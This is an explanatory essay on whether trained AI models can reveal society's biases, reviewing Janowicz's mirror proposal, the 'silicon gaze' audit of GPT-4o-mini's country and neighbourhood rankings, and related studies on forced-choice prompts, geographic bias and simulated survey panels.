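# Studying Society Through Trained AI Models: What They Can and Cannot Reveal About the Data and the World Behind Them

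## The proposal and the steps from society to a model's answer

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a large and varied body of data, that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The best-known ones, such as the models behind ChatGPT, work with language; others make or classify images. Because their training data consists largely of things that people have written, photographed and labelled, some geographers and social scientists want to use the models to study society. They would ask a model many questions, or examine the numbers inside it, and infer something about the people whose words and pictures it was trained on.

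Training a language model has two main phases. In pretraining, the first and larger phase, developers take a training corpus (the body of text the model learns from), split it into words and pieces of words, and have the model predict each piece from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. If "Brazil" often appears near "football" in the corpus, the model becomes more likely to predict "football" in text about Brazil, without anyone entering that fact by hand. In post-training, developers train the model further on sample instructions and on human ratings of its replies, which makes it more helpful and polite and determines what it declines to say. A base model has gone through pretraining only.

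As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with access to the model's internals can record. A learned feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input, such as a text being about a cold country or a photograph containing trees.

### Janowicz's proposal

When researchers find that a model carries stereotypes about people or places, they usually try to remove them. In *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, a chapter on the ethics of using AI in geography, the geographer Krzysztof Janowicz (2023) points out that removing the stereotypes also hides them. If a model has absorbed racism or regional prejudice from its data, it holds a record of them on a scale that geography and the social sciences have never had, and researchers could study that record as well as correct it.

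One of Janowicz's examples is a model that rates how safe or walkable city streets look. A critic would say that such ratings will harm poor districts. Janowicz would also ask which learned features led to a low rating, and what would have to change in the street to raise it. If the answer were shop signs in a foreign language rather than broken paving, researchers would learn something about the people whose judgements trained the model. He therefore replaces the image of the model as a parrot with that of a distorted mirror. He adds that very large models deserve study for their own sake, as some of the most complex artefacts any society has made. This last claim does not depend on what models reveal about society, and some later work goes further and credits them with a culture of their own.

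The mirror comparison depends on a link from data to society. Janowicz describes model behaviour as "reflections of the underlying data and thereby society", but the chapter reports no study that tests this link, only some informal trials that he calls unrepresentative. He gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 20 prompts for a forest and got mostly foggy, autumnal pine woods, with no snow, night scenes or rainforest. The prompt "Chinese Mountains" mostly produced peaks mixed with fragments of the Great Wall, while "Mountains in China" did not. The two phrases mean much the same, so at least part of the difference came from the wording and how it has been used in picture captions, not from any belief about China.

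The proposal draws on two older ideas in geography. One is the modifiable areal unit problem, which is that statistics about areas change when someone redraws the boundaries. Suppose four city blocks form a square, each with 1,000 residents, and last year the two western blocks had 10 burglaries each and the two eastern blocks had 30 each. Merging the blocks into northern and southern districts gives 40 burglaries in each district, while merging the same blocks into western and eastern districts gives 20 in the west and 60 in the east. Geographers long treated this as a nuisance. They can't eliminate it, but they can learn from it by asking which results hold when the boundaries change, which don't, and why. Janowicz wants researchers to treat models the same way. The natural equivalent of redrawing a boundary is to reword the question or swap the model and see what changes in the answers.

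The other idea is the geographic information observatory. In the workshop paper *Towards Geographic Information Observatories*, Janowicz, Adams and colleagues (2014) proposed that geographers study the universe of information much as astronomers study the sky, "without necessarily relating it back to the physical universe". A follow-up by McKenzie and Janowicz (2015), *Information Observatories*, explained that researchers who draw on one data source may mistake its quirks for facts about people. For example, they could learn how users get round Twitter's character limit without learning how people communicate. An observatory that takes in many sources would show which patterns persist across them.

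*Observatories, Laboratories and Experiments in Geographical Information Science* (2015) objected that the observatory concept does not transfer to the field without changes. Adams and Gahegan (2020), in *We Need to Rethink How We Describe and Organize Spatial Information*, treated researchers themselves, and how they use data, as the thing to observe. Miller (2017), in *Geographic information observatories and opportunistic GIScience*, hoped that observatories would yield insight into both the information and the human systems it describes. This is close to what Janowicz asked of models six years later, and it is a much bigger request than the one made in 2014. Astronomers can infer a star's temperature from its light because they know how light travels and what a lens does to it, but there is no comparable theory of how a society shapes a model's output.

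### Parrots, prices and power

Janowicz titles this part of the chapter "Parrots as a Chance" in response to a critique of language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Janowicz calls the parrot analogy deeply misleading because it implies that nobody can learn anything new from such a model.

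The two sides are closer on this point than their names suggest. A model that parrots its training text is decent evidence of what that text says, and Bender and colleagues themselves treat demonstrations of bias in models as extremely valuable. But they deny that the people who wrote the text represent everybody. They argue that web text over-represents dominant viewpoints at every stage, from who gets online to what survives filtering. They also doubt the tools used to measure bias. One widely used toxicity scorer gives higher scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups, and an auditor has to know beforehand which social categories matter, which differs between cultures. They propose that developers collect only as much data as they can document. Researchers could then examine the data directly and would have less need to infer its contents from a model.

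A more hospitable view comes from a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as means by which people use information that other people have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know. A model does something similar for a corpus, and like a price it is a "lossy" summary: incomplete, selective, and impossible to run backwards. (They also hold that such models are not intelligent agents in the making, which is a separate and far more contested claim; the use of models as instruments doesn't depend on it.)

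If model output is like a price, it can reveal something about the world without revealing the cause. A trader who sees the price of copper rise can infer that copper has become scarcer relative to demand, but not whether a mine flooded or a factory opened. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of simulated Czech voters, is similarly modest. It treats model output as a picture of how online discourse links demographics to voting, not as an explanation or forecast of how Czechs vote.

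Summaries can also benefit some people at the expense of others. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher-priced grade, and the farmers who had sold them the good grain got none of the extra money. A model's categories might favour some groups over others in the same way.

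Some geographers consider this the main thing to know about models. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) argue that bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI rather than an anomaly for engineers to correct, and that it is rooted in centuries of uneven record-keeping and in the choices of mostly white, male, Western developers. The title adapts the "male gaze" of film theory. Janowicz hopes to learn about society from models, whereas these three geographers study what shapes the models and who owns them. They warn against sorting a model's rankings of places into correct and incorrect. That caution makes sense for questions such as where people are smarter or more beautiful. It fits less well where decent records exist, because without checking a ranking's accuracy, a researcher cannot tell whether Brazil's place in a ranking by crime reflects prejudice or actual crime.

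### From two countries to one word

Kerche and colleagues asked one of the models behind ChatGPT 20.3 million short comparison questions, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The model had to answer with one name. Suppose it answered Germany.

Several steps connect life in the two countries to that word. People record some of what happens in a society, and developers collect some of those records. Pretraining turns the collection into a model's parameters, and post-training adjusts them. A researcher then words a question, and the model returns an answer. Each step can lose or add information.

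The first step is recording, which is uneven. Most burglaries leave a line in a police file or nothing at all, while a spectacular murder can generate thousands of articles, a film and guidebook warnings. The people who write online also aren't representative of the population. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, and surveys in which women and girls made up 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's editors. Coverage is the amount of recorded material about a place or group, as distinct from what that material says. Brazil might have a lot of coverage and a bad reputation, while a small island state might have little coverage and no reputation at all. Kerche and colleagues make the same distinction between "availability bias", which concerns how much text there is, and "pattern bias", which concerns how the text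 portrays a place.

Collection then captures only part of the record. OpenAI assembled the corpus for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from Reddit. For its successor, GPT-3, it filtered a huge web crawl with a classifier that picked out pages resembling that earlier collection, Wikipedia and books. Nobody measured what else the filter removed. Another corpus excluded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, and Bender and colleagues argue that this must have reduced the amount of writing by and for LGBTQ people. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, so what Brazilians tell each other about crime in Portuguese had little chance to influence the model. Image collections are similarly skewed. Janowicz cites a finding that six countries in Europe and North America supplied 60% of the locatable pictures in one large dataset, and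 that China supplied 1% and India 2.1% of those in another.

Collections also contain more data from the past as a whole than from recent years, so models start out dated and are slow to change. Janowicz calls this historic drag. A system may treat being a man as a requirement for a US president as well as for a pope, though it is true by definition only for a pope. If a country's murder rate halved over the last three years, decades of earlier reporting would still outweigh reports of the fall. Unlike a survey, which has a date, a model's answer mixes data from many years in proportions that are unknown outside the developer and perhaps inside it too.

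Pretraining compresses whatever data the developers collected. Farrell and Shalizi note that a statistical model trained for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, and may give no sign that a case is rare. For example, a model asked to compare Brunei and the Marshall Islands can name one as promptly as when it compares Germany and Brazil, even though it has far less data to draw on.

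Post-training adds different material. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets for cultural content such as festivals, food, norms and local knowledge. About 65% of the items in a sample of web text for pretraining contained such content, compared with 12% in a popular set of training instructions, 18% in a set of rated answers and under 1% in a set of reasoning exercises. Much of the drop is due to subject matter, since mathematics makes up about 42% of the tagged instruction items and nearly nine-tenths of the reasoning items.

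The comparison probably overstates the fall. The tagger read whole documents from the web but only the prompts from the later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention something cultural than a one-line request. The tagger also agreed only weakly with human judges on English items, though the judges agreed little better with one another. The fall is not inevitable either, since 68% of the items in an instruction set written by a multilingual community of volunteers had cultural content. Scarce cultural material in the later stages does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, but it means those stages give the model little practice in using it. They have much more effect on its tone and refusals. Kerche and colleagues found the model most evasive about which people are uglier or more stupid, and least evasive about matters like a country's safety. They strongly suspect that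 human ratings caused this pattern, but they lacked the access to the model they needed to prove it.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. By default, ChatGPT answered a question about the best country in the world with a long list of criteria. The researchers therefore instructed the model to pick one and reply with only a name, which produces a winner even where the model would otherwise have hedged. The reply doesn't show how strongly the model favored that winner. If a system always returns its most likely word, a model that gives Germany a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% will return the same answer. Models' answers can also end up in later training data, because people publish what models write and developers collect it for the next corpus.

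The reply "Germany" has at least five possible causes, which can all operate together. It may reflect real crime, since Brazil's murder rate is many times Germany's and the model would learn this from accurate reporting. It may reflect what people write about crime in thrillers, travel warnings and jokes, which could make Brazil seem less safe even if the two rates were equal. It may reflect coverage, if the model tends to choose whichever country its corpus describes more fully, whatever the topic. Post-training could have pushed the model towards official indicators or towards answers that human raters found acceptable. The form of the question may also have produced the reply, because it requires choosing one country without specifying what "safer" means, such as safer from robbery or from floods, and for whom.

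If a model's safety ranking of countries matches crime statistics, that does not prove the model learned about crime. The match could come from a confounder, a factor that influences both of the things being compared and so can create a misleading link between them. National income is an obvious candidate. Richer countries tend to have fewer murders, and they also tend to be written about more, and more kindly. A model that had learned a good deal about wealth but nothing about crime could still produce a safety ranking that follows murder rates fairly well.

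Asking more questions of the same sort won't help much either. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, argues that when models distort or erase marginal cultures, evaluation alone does not show where in the pipeline the failure enters, and that finding out takes causal studies connecting training choices to behaviour. Comparing models can at least rule out some explanations. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) argues that if different model families overlook the same places, the gap is unlikely to be one model's quirk and points to the digital ecosystem that all of them learn from. That seems right, but developers draw on overlapping crawls of the same web and filter them in similar ways. A gap that every model shares could therefore still come from how the data was collected and filtered, and people in the overlooked places may have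 written about them.

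## Asking a model to rank places

Kerche and colleagues used one template for all 20.3 million of their questions, including the one about Germany and Brazil, and changed only the places and the quality being compared. They also asked which New York neighbourhood has better pizza, SoHo or the Upper West Side. They sent the questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, between March and May 2025.

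### From answers to scores

The team wrote 311 comparisons, avoiding questions that a reader could settle by looking up a figure. Some of the qualities compared have fairly good measures (which country has the fastest-growing tech sector), some have loose ones (where people are happier) and some have none (where people are smellier).

The comparisons covered places at four scales. The largest set was 197 countries, made up of the members of the United Nations plus Kosovo, Palestine, Taiwan and Western Sahara. The other sets were the states of the US (50) and Brazil (27), the bigger cities of the US (91) and the UK (79), and neighbourhoods in New York (73), London (51) and Rio de Janeiro (38). The researchers picked the US, the UK and Brazil because they know these countries well enough to notice a strange result.

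Each pair of places of the same kind appeared twice, once in each order. For countries, that makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. The other seven sets add 26,716, bringing the number to 65,328. Multiplied by 311 comparisons, that comes to 20.3 million, so the total is only large enough for each question to have been asked once in each order.

The order of the names matters because in early tests GPT-4o-mini answered some questions by always choosing the country named first. The scoring therefore uses both orders. A country gains a point for each opponent it beats in both, loses a point for each opponent that beats it in both, and gets nothing if the two answers differ, so scores can range from −196 to 196. If the model always picked the first name, all 197 countries would score zero.

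Suppose Germany beats 120 countries in both orders, loses to 30 and splits with 46. Its score is 120 − 30 = 90. Another country that beats 90 countries and splits with the other 106 would also score 90. The two would share a rank, although the model gave a clear answer for about three-quarters of Germany's opponents and fewer than half of the other country's.

When the researchers repeated a question, the model gave the same answer 97% of the time. But they had set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to 0.1, and at that setting even a modest preference produces nearly the same answer every time. A model that picks Germany over another country 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it about 98% of the time at 0.1.

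The study used GPT-4o-mini because it cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o. To check the substitution, it compared the two models on one question, which country "is more LGBTQ+ friendly", and their choices differed in 3% of cases. Models can draw on laws and published indices to answer that question, so the two might well disagree more about vibes.

The models' preferences were also not always consistent. A model that picks France over Italy for bread, and Italy over Turkey, would be expected to pick France over Turkey, but neither GPT-4o nor any other model tested followed this rule reliably. The researchers therefore asked about every pair of countries instead of sorting them with fewer questions. The inconsistency also makes the final ranking partly a product of the scoring, since adding up wins and losses puts the countries in order even when the individual answers don't form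 a consistent order.

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Some refusals were a plain "Neither", and others were essays of more than 500 words. One response to whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi was "Japan". A tie can result from the model's tendency to pick whichever country is named first, while refusals more likely come from post-training, so counting the two together hides a difference in cause.

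### What came out on top

All the high-income countries ranked in the top band for "smarter", along with several emerging economies such as China and India. Chad ranked last, and Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle. France ranked first for both "more artsy" and "better bread". Much of Africa, the Arabian Peninsula and parts of Central Asia ranked low for artsiness, though Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia ranked higher than their neighbours, and China was near the middle. Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula also ranked low for bread. The lowest-ranked countries on these two maps were ones with small populations, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands.

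Poorer countries ranked high in some categories. Costa Rica came first for vibes and Iran for poetry traditions, and Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music.

A similar divide appeared within countries. Among Brazilian states, São Paulo, Minas Gerais and the Federal District scored highest for "smarter". Scores were far lower for Amazonas and Maranhão, which are in the poorer north, where most people are Black, Indigenous or of mixed descent. In London, New York and Rio, the neighbourhoods that scored higher for "more beautiful" people tended to be whiter, richer or both.

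A city could still rank well on some traits and poorly on others. According to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, Chicago ranked as the 15th smartest of 91 American cities and among the ten most fashionable, but also as the 13th smelliest and among the ten least friendly. A general bias toward big, well-known cities could not produce that combination by itself. The model must have learned something more specific about Chicago, or about cities like it.

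### Five proposed biases

Kerche and colleagues sort the possible causes into five biases. They arrived at the list by comparing rankings and maps, with earlier research on AI bias in mind, and present it as their own educated interpretation.

| Bias | Proposed cause | A ranking the authors explain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Developers can collect far more text about some places than others, most of it in English | China only middling for "more artsy" |
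| Pattern | The model favours a place whose name often occurs near words for the quality | Rich countries high and Chad last for "smarter" |
| Averaging | The model condenses many sources into one widely acceptable story and loses the rest | Iran first for poetry traditions |
| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes that are too mild for safety training to remove | Costa Rica first for vibes, North Korea first for stinginess |
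| Proxy | Something countable stands in for something vague | The US and Israel high for "entrepreneurial spirit", with venture capital as the stand-in |

All five are plausible, but the audit measured none of them. OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o-mini's training text, so the team could not count how often "smart" occurs near "Finland" or "Chad". The authors still write that the "smarter" ranking simply reproduces the prevalence of phrases like "smart Finns" on the web. In a note, they more accurately describe their discussion of such links as "interpretive rather than statistically measured and correlated". The audit did find that Chad ranked last, but the explanation based on web phrases is a hypothesis about text the team had not seen.

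Rankings alone can test some of these hypotheses. In its simplest form, availability means that the model picks whichever name appeared more often in its training data, so the US should beat Chad for both "smarter" and "more stupid". Pattern bias predicts that the US wins for "smarter" and loses for "more stupid". In the neighbourhood results, the pattern was reportedly consistent when the model was asked which areas were uglier, more ignorant or smellier. If that means the poorer areas ranked higher on those questions, familiarity can't be the main cause at that scale. North Korea's results also count against familiarity, since it came first for stinginess and last for vibes.

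Reversing the question doesn't always settle the matter. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models*, models judged countries on several tasks.

This 2026 audit found that Western industrialised countries ranked as more credible and resilient on some tasks. When the task concerned breaches of international law, however, powerful countries did badly whether they were Western or not. This could be because powerful countries appear often in the news, because of the content of that news, or because they fight more wars.

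Availability can also affect rankings more subtly, because a model trained on little text about a country may fall back on its associations with poor countries in general. That would put Chad last for "smarter" and first for "more stupid", exactly as pattern bias would, so we couldn't distinguish the two from rankings alone.

Proxy bias leads to a distinct prediction where reputation and published figures disagree. If venture capital stands in for entrepreneurial spirit, a country with a lot of venture capital should rank high even if its reputation is dull. Testing this requires comparing the rankings with official figures, which the paper leaves for later work.

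Pattern and trope bias are harder to separate, because a trope is a frequent pattern that readers consider shallow. The two differ in the quality of the text, not in what the model does with it. The paper's own examples cross categories, since it lists "beautiful Persian poetry" as a typical trope but explains Iran's first place for poetry by averaging.

The averaging explanation has a worse problem because no ranking could count against it if thin data can push a country to either end. The paper argues that Iran came first because the data contained so little Persian text that one famous association dominated, and that Western Sahara came last for musicians because its music has left only scattered traces online. Iran's place may not need a bias to explain it, since Persian poetry has been famous for centuries and many well-read people would give the same answer.

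### Why the authors do not mark the answers

Kerche and colleagues chose not to score the model's choices as right or wrong, partly because they picked questions without an agreed answer. They also see bias as intrinsic to these models, so they would rather ask whose view of the world a ranking reproduces than count errors for engineers to fix. Their third reason is lack of space.

The first reason is convincing for vibes, but the paper does not apply it entirely consistently. It presents China's middling ranking for artsiness as a sign of missing data because China has thousands of years of visual and literary tradition, and it makes a similar argument about African bread. Both arguments assume that the places deserved higher rankings.

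Publicity for the audit made a stronger claim. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* quotes Graham as saying that AI trained on biased data amplifies the bias. The audit measured only the answers. To show amplification, researchers would also have to measure the bias in the training text and find that the bias in the answers is larger.

### An earlier audit with a control

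Two years earlier, in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate one place at a time. In each prompt, they gave a location's coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places, and asked for a number from 0.0 to 9.9 relative to all other inhabited places on Earth. GPT-4 Turbo rated population density at 9.5 for a block in midtown Manhattan. The team mapped about 2,000 locations and tested five models of the time.

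The researchers first asked models to rate places on six topics that have reliable data, including rainfall, temperature and infant mortality. The ratings tracked the data well, with rank correlations of up to 0.89 (1 means that two lists have the same order, 0 that their orders are unrelated). They then asked for ratings of residents' average likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic, and compared these with infant survival, as a stand-in for living standards. For intelligence, the correlation was 0.67 in Google's Gemini Pro, 0.62 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.22 in GPT-4 Turbo.

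The study also had a control that the later audit lacks. The researchers asked models to rate places on things that should hardly vary, such as residents' body temperature, the length of pregnancy and the flux of neutrinos from the sun. The models' maps for these topics showed little agreement. If models gave higher numbers to rich or familiar places whatever the topic, the neutrino map should have looked like the intelligence map.

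To compare models, Manvi and colleagues defined a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. If a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and a MAD of 1, it scores 0.6 when it answers every question and 0.6 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.15 when it answers half of them. The average score over the five topics was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Meta's Llama 2.

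The score assumes that an ideal model would rate every place the same, rate at random or refuse. That is a reasonable standard for morality. But the score rewards refusal, and a model that refuses may have absorbed the same associations as one that answers.

The researchers found evidence of this. OpenAI's interface let them see the probability of each possible digit, so they could calculate an average rating weighted by those probabilities. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo prints a 5 for both Norway and Niger, but a 6 was slightly more likely for Norway. The weighted ratings would differ even though the printed ones are the same. With weighted ratings, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.59 for intelligence and from 0.10 to 0.55 for morality. Some differences between weighted ratings were as small as the fourth decimal place and would matter little to a user, but the weighted ratings are more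 informative for someone studying what the model absorbed from its data.

### Letting the model decline to choose

According to Axios, OpenAI responded to the silicon gaze audit by saying that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT or how current models behave. These are separate objections, and there is decent evidence on both.

The clearest experiment on forced choice is in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales, a four-point scale that forced a preference and a five-point scale that added a neutral midpoint. A hierarchy of countries appeared again on the four-point scale, but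 on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

They conclude that such preferences largely come from how researchers ask the question. That may be too strong. A hierarchy that appears whenever the model has to choose is not random noise, and post-training may have taught the model to answer "No preference" about human lives. The two scales seem to measure different things. The five-point scale records the model's answers when it can decline to choose, which matters for users. The four-point scale records which way its answers lean when it can't decline, which may still carry information about the training text. But the four-point scale can't support a statement such as "GPT-4o thinks Brazilians matter less", and most of the silicon gaze rankings can't support such statements either.

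How often a model declines to choose depends heavily on the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" when asking about their preferences, and the models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of ten models from 2024, put 100 either/or questions to each, such as whether Spain or India would win a football final between equally talented teams. Many of the questions required a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 named a place in 95 answers, GPT-4o in 58 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. The study counts every such answer as bias, so its score measures how willing a model is to choose, not which places it favours. A model that picked at random every time would get the worst possible score.

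Smaller changes in a question's format can also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. A trivial change in format could therefore shift a model's answer by more than countries typically differ.

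Models still favor some places when they aren't forced to choose between them. *Location Not Found* (2026) gave 32 models, with no instructions, questions that didn't name a country but whose answers depend on one. An invented example is "What number do I call in an emergency?" Most of the models assumed an American setting. Answers that fit the US made up 26% of the answers in the dataset but 50% of the models' answers. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

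### Newer models

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared models' rankings of countries with a reference ranking meant to be neutral. In one of its tests, all four models almost always ranked the US above its reference position and mostly ranked China below, while results for Russia were mixed. Such results are only as reliable as the reference ranking, but stating that ranking openly lets critics dispute it.

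In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the silicon gaze audit. They kept the paired questions but cut the list to 15 countries and six qualities: vibes, beauty, coolness, interesting culture, democracy and life expectancy. They tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral. They let each model reason briefly before choosing, and asked every question in five settings: on its own, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script.

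The setting changed the rankings a good deal. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and quality, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of cases, against about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with significant differences in 33 of 60 cases. On one of the Llama models, they also tried rewording the instructions and changing the temperature, which produced significant differences in only 10% and 5% of cases respectively. So an auditor who gets the same answer after rewording a question has not shown that the result would hold in a different setting.

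The direction of the tilt also varied. On the four subjective qualities, the Mistral and Claude models and Qwen, a Chinese model, tended to favour the eight Global South countries, which included Brazil, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, over the seven richer ones. In Claude's answers, Nigeria beat all 14 other countries for cooler people, while the US beat only China and Saudi Arabia. India beat all 14 others for interesting culture.

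This is less of a reversal of the earlier audit than it looks. GPT-4o-mini was not among the five models, and the new study did not ask where people are smarter. Vibes and culture are also the kind of quality on which Kerche and colleagues had found Costa Rica, Iran and Nigeria doing well. The new study does show that language models don't always favour rich countries, and that a model's home country doesn't determine which way it leans.

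Each of the five models leaned more towards richer countries than its own average when given the bare question, and more towards the Global South when writing a video script. The silicon gaze audit used the bare question throughout. Trhlik and colleagues infer that this question is one setting among others rather than a neutral baseline, and that audits relying on it test models near the point where they lean most towards the Global North.

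This may be useful to anyone who wants to study text through models. Travel videos and news reports describe Nigeria differently, and a model writing in one of these styles may draw more on what it learned from text of that kind. Comparing the settings would then be a little like redrawing the boundaries on Janowicz's map. Trhlik and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that pretraining causes the shifts because the shifts appeared in models from three countries. But the models might instead be predicting what the audience for a video script wants to hear. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and it included no base models, which would have shown whether the shifts exist before post-training.

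## Checking model answers against surveys, statistics and archives

Governments publish murder rates, so a researcher who asks a model whether Germany or Brazil is safer can check the answer. In many studies, researchers ask a model about a place or a population, find an independent record of the same thing, and measure how closely the model's answer matches it. The hard part is choosing the record, because a question about safety has at least three possible right answers.

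Researchers can check a model's answers about crime against three things. The first is what actually happens, such as the number of robberies and killings in each country. The second is what people believe, which a survey can measure by asking residents whether they feel safe walking home at night. The third is what people write, which a researcher could measure by counting mentions of violence in newspapers and guidebooks. These can differ a lot. Psychologists have found that people largely agree with one another about the character of different nations, but that their ratings don't match the average personalities of people who live there. A model that repeated those ratings would accurately report what people believe but not what the residents are like. Similarly, a model's scores for how safe streets look could match residents' fears, recorded crime, both or neither.

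A check is most informative where the records disagree. If crime statistics, surveys and newspapers all put Germany ahead of Brazil, a model that does the same matches all three, so the check can't show which of them its answer reflects.

The choice of agreement measure matters too. If a model doubled the true figure for each of 30 countries, it would rank them correctly and its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true figures, despite the large errors.

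### Counties and coordinates

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tests models on facts more obscure than national murder rates. It put 14,782 questions about 526 US counties to 11 models (13 if the two tested both with and without web search are counted twice). Of these questions, 6,120 were built from official statistics, covering 34 indicators for 180 counties. Half of them ask for a number, such as a county's median household income, and half compare two counties. An OpenAI model wrote the rest from local news stories and posts in local Reddit forums. One of these asks what year a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Montana.

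| Model | Correct, non-numerical questions (%) | Correct, numerical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 3.1 |

The scoring accounts for some of the gap between the columns. A number counts as correct only if it is within 2% of the official figure, so if a county's median income is $60,000, an answer of $62,000 is wrong. The numerical scores measure recall of exact figures, so a model could rank all 180 counties by income fairly well and still score close to zero.

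Gao and colleagues report that web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Pro's own accuracy by 4.3 points. They also attribute the low scores to the architecture of current models, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that very few documents probably give the exact share of a county's residents who have lived in the same home for five years. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer ones know.

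An older study shows how much depends on the way a researcher identifies the place. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) found that coordinates alone were ineffective for predicting population density. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further) on 1,000 locations with known densities and tested it on 2,000 others. They measured success with r², the square of the correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation the predictions account for. With only a latitude and longitude, GPT-3.5 reached 0.22 and Llama 2 reached zero.

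The team then added to the prompt the address and the names, distances and directions of the ten nearest places on OpenStreetMap, a free online map. This raised r² to 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for Llama 2. For a block in midtown Manhattan with a correct rating of 9.0, GPT-3.5 answered 5.2 from the coordinates alone and 9.0 from the longer prompt. Removing the coordinates from the longer prompt only lowered r² from 0.73 to 0.72, so they contributed almost nothing once the names were there.

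The extra lines could have revealed the answer, because ten named places within a mile of each other suggest a city. Manvi and colleagues therefore fed the same information to simpler prediction methods, and the best of these reached 0.42. Satellite images of lights at night reached 0.62. So GPT-3.5 added information beyond what was in the prompt, and it seems to have stored that information under place names, which is how people write about places. But the researchers used 1,000 known answers to extract it, so the result doesn't show what the model would output if simply asked. Other researchers estimate county statistics from a model's activations instead of its written answers.

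### Simulated survey respondents

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring what people believe by surveying a language model instead of people. They turned the characteristics of each real participant in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of voters, into a short backstory. They then gave GPT-3 each backstory followed by a question and recorded the answers, which together are called a silicon sample. The relationships among these answers, such as the link between a person's background and vote, resembled those in the real survey, though the match was weak for political independents. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to predict individuals.

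Later researchers have tested how closely models' answers match survey responses, and have found that the averages tend to match well. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the ANES.

A good average does not require simulated people, however. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared panels of up to 500 simulated Americans or Germans with a direct question about what share of the population would choose each answer. The panels missed the published figures by 12.4 percentage points on average and the direct question by 6.3, and the direct question did better in all nine comparisons. (Doudkin works for an AI company, Minds AI Labs.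 Asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of a yes or no gave an error of 5.3, so panels can do well too if they don't have to commit.)

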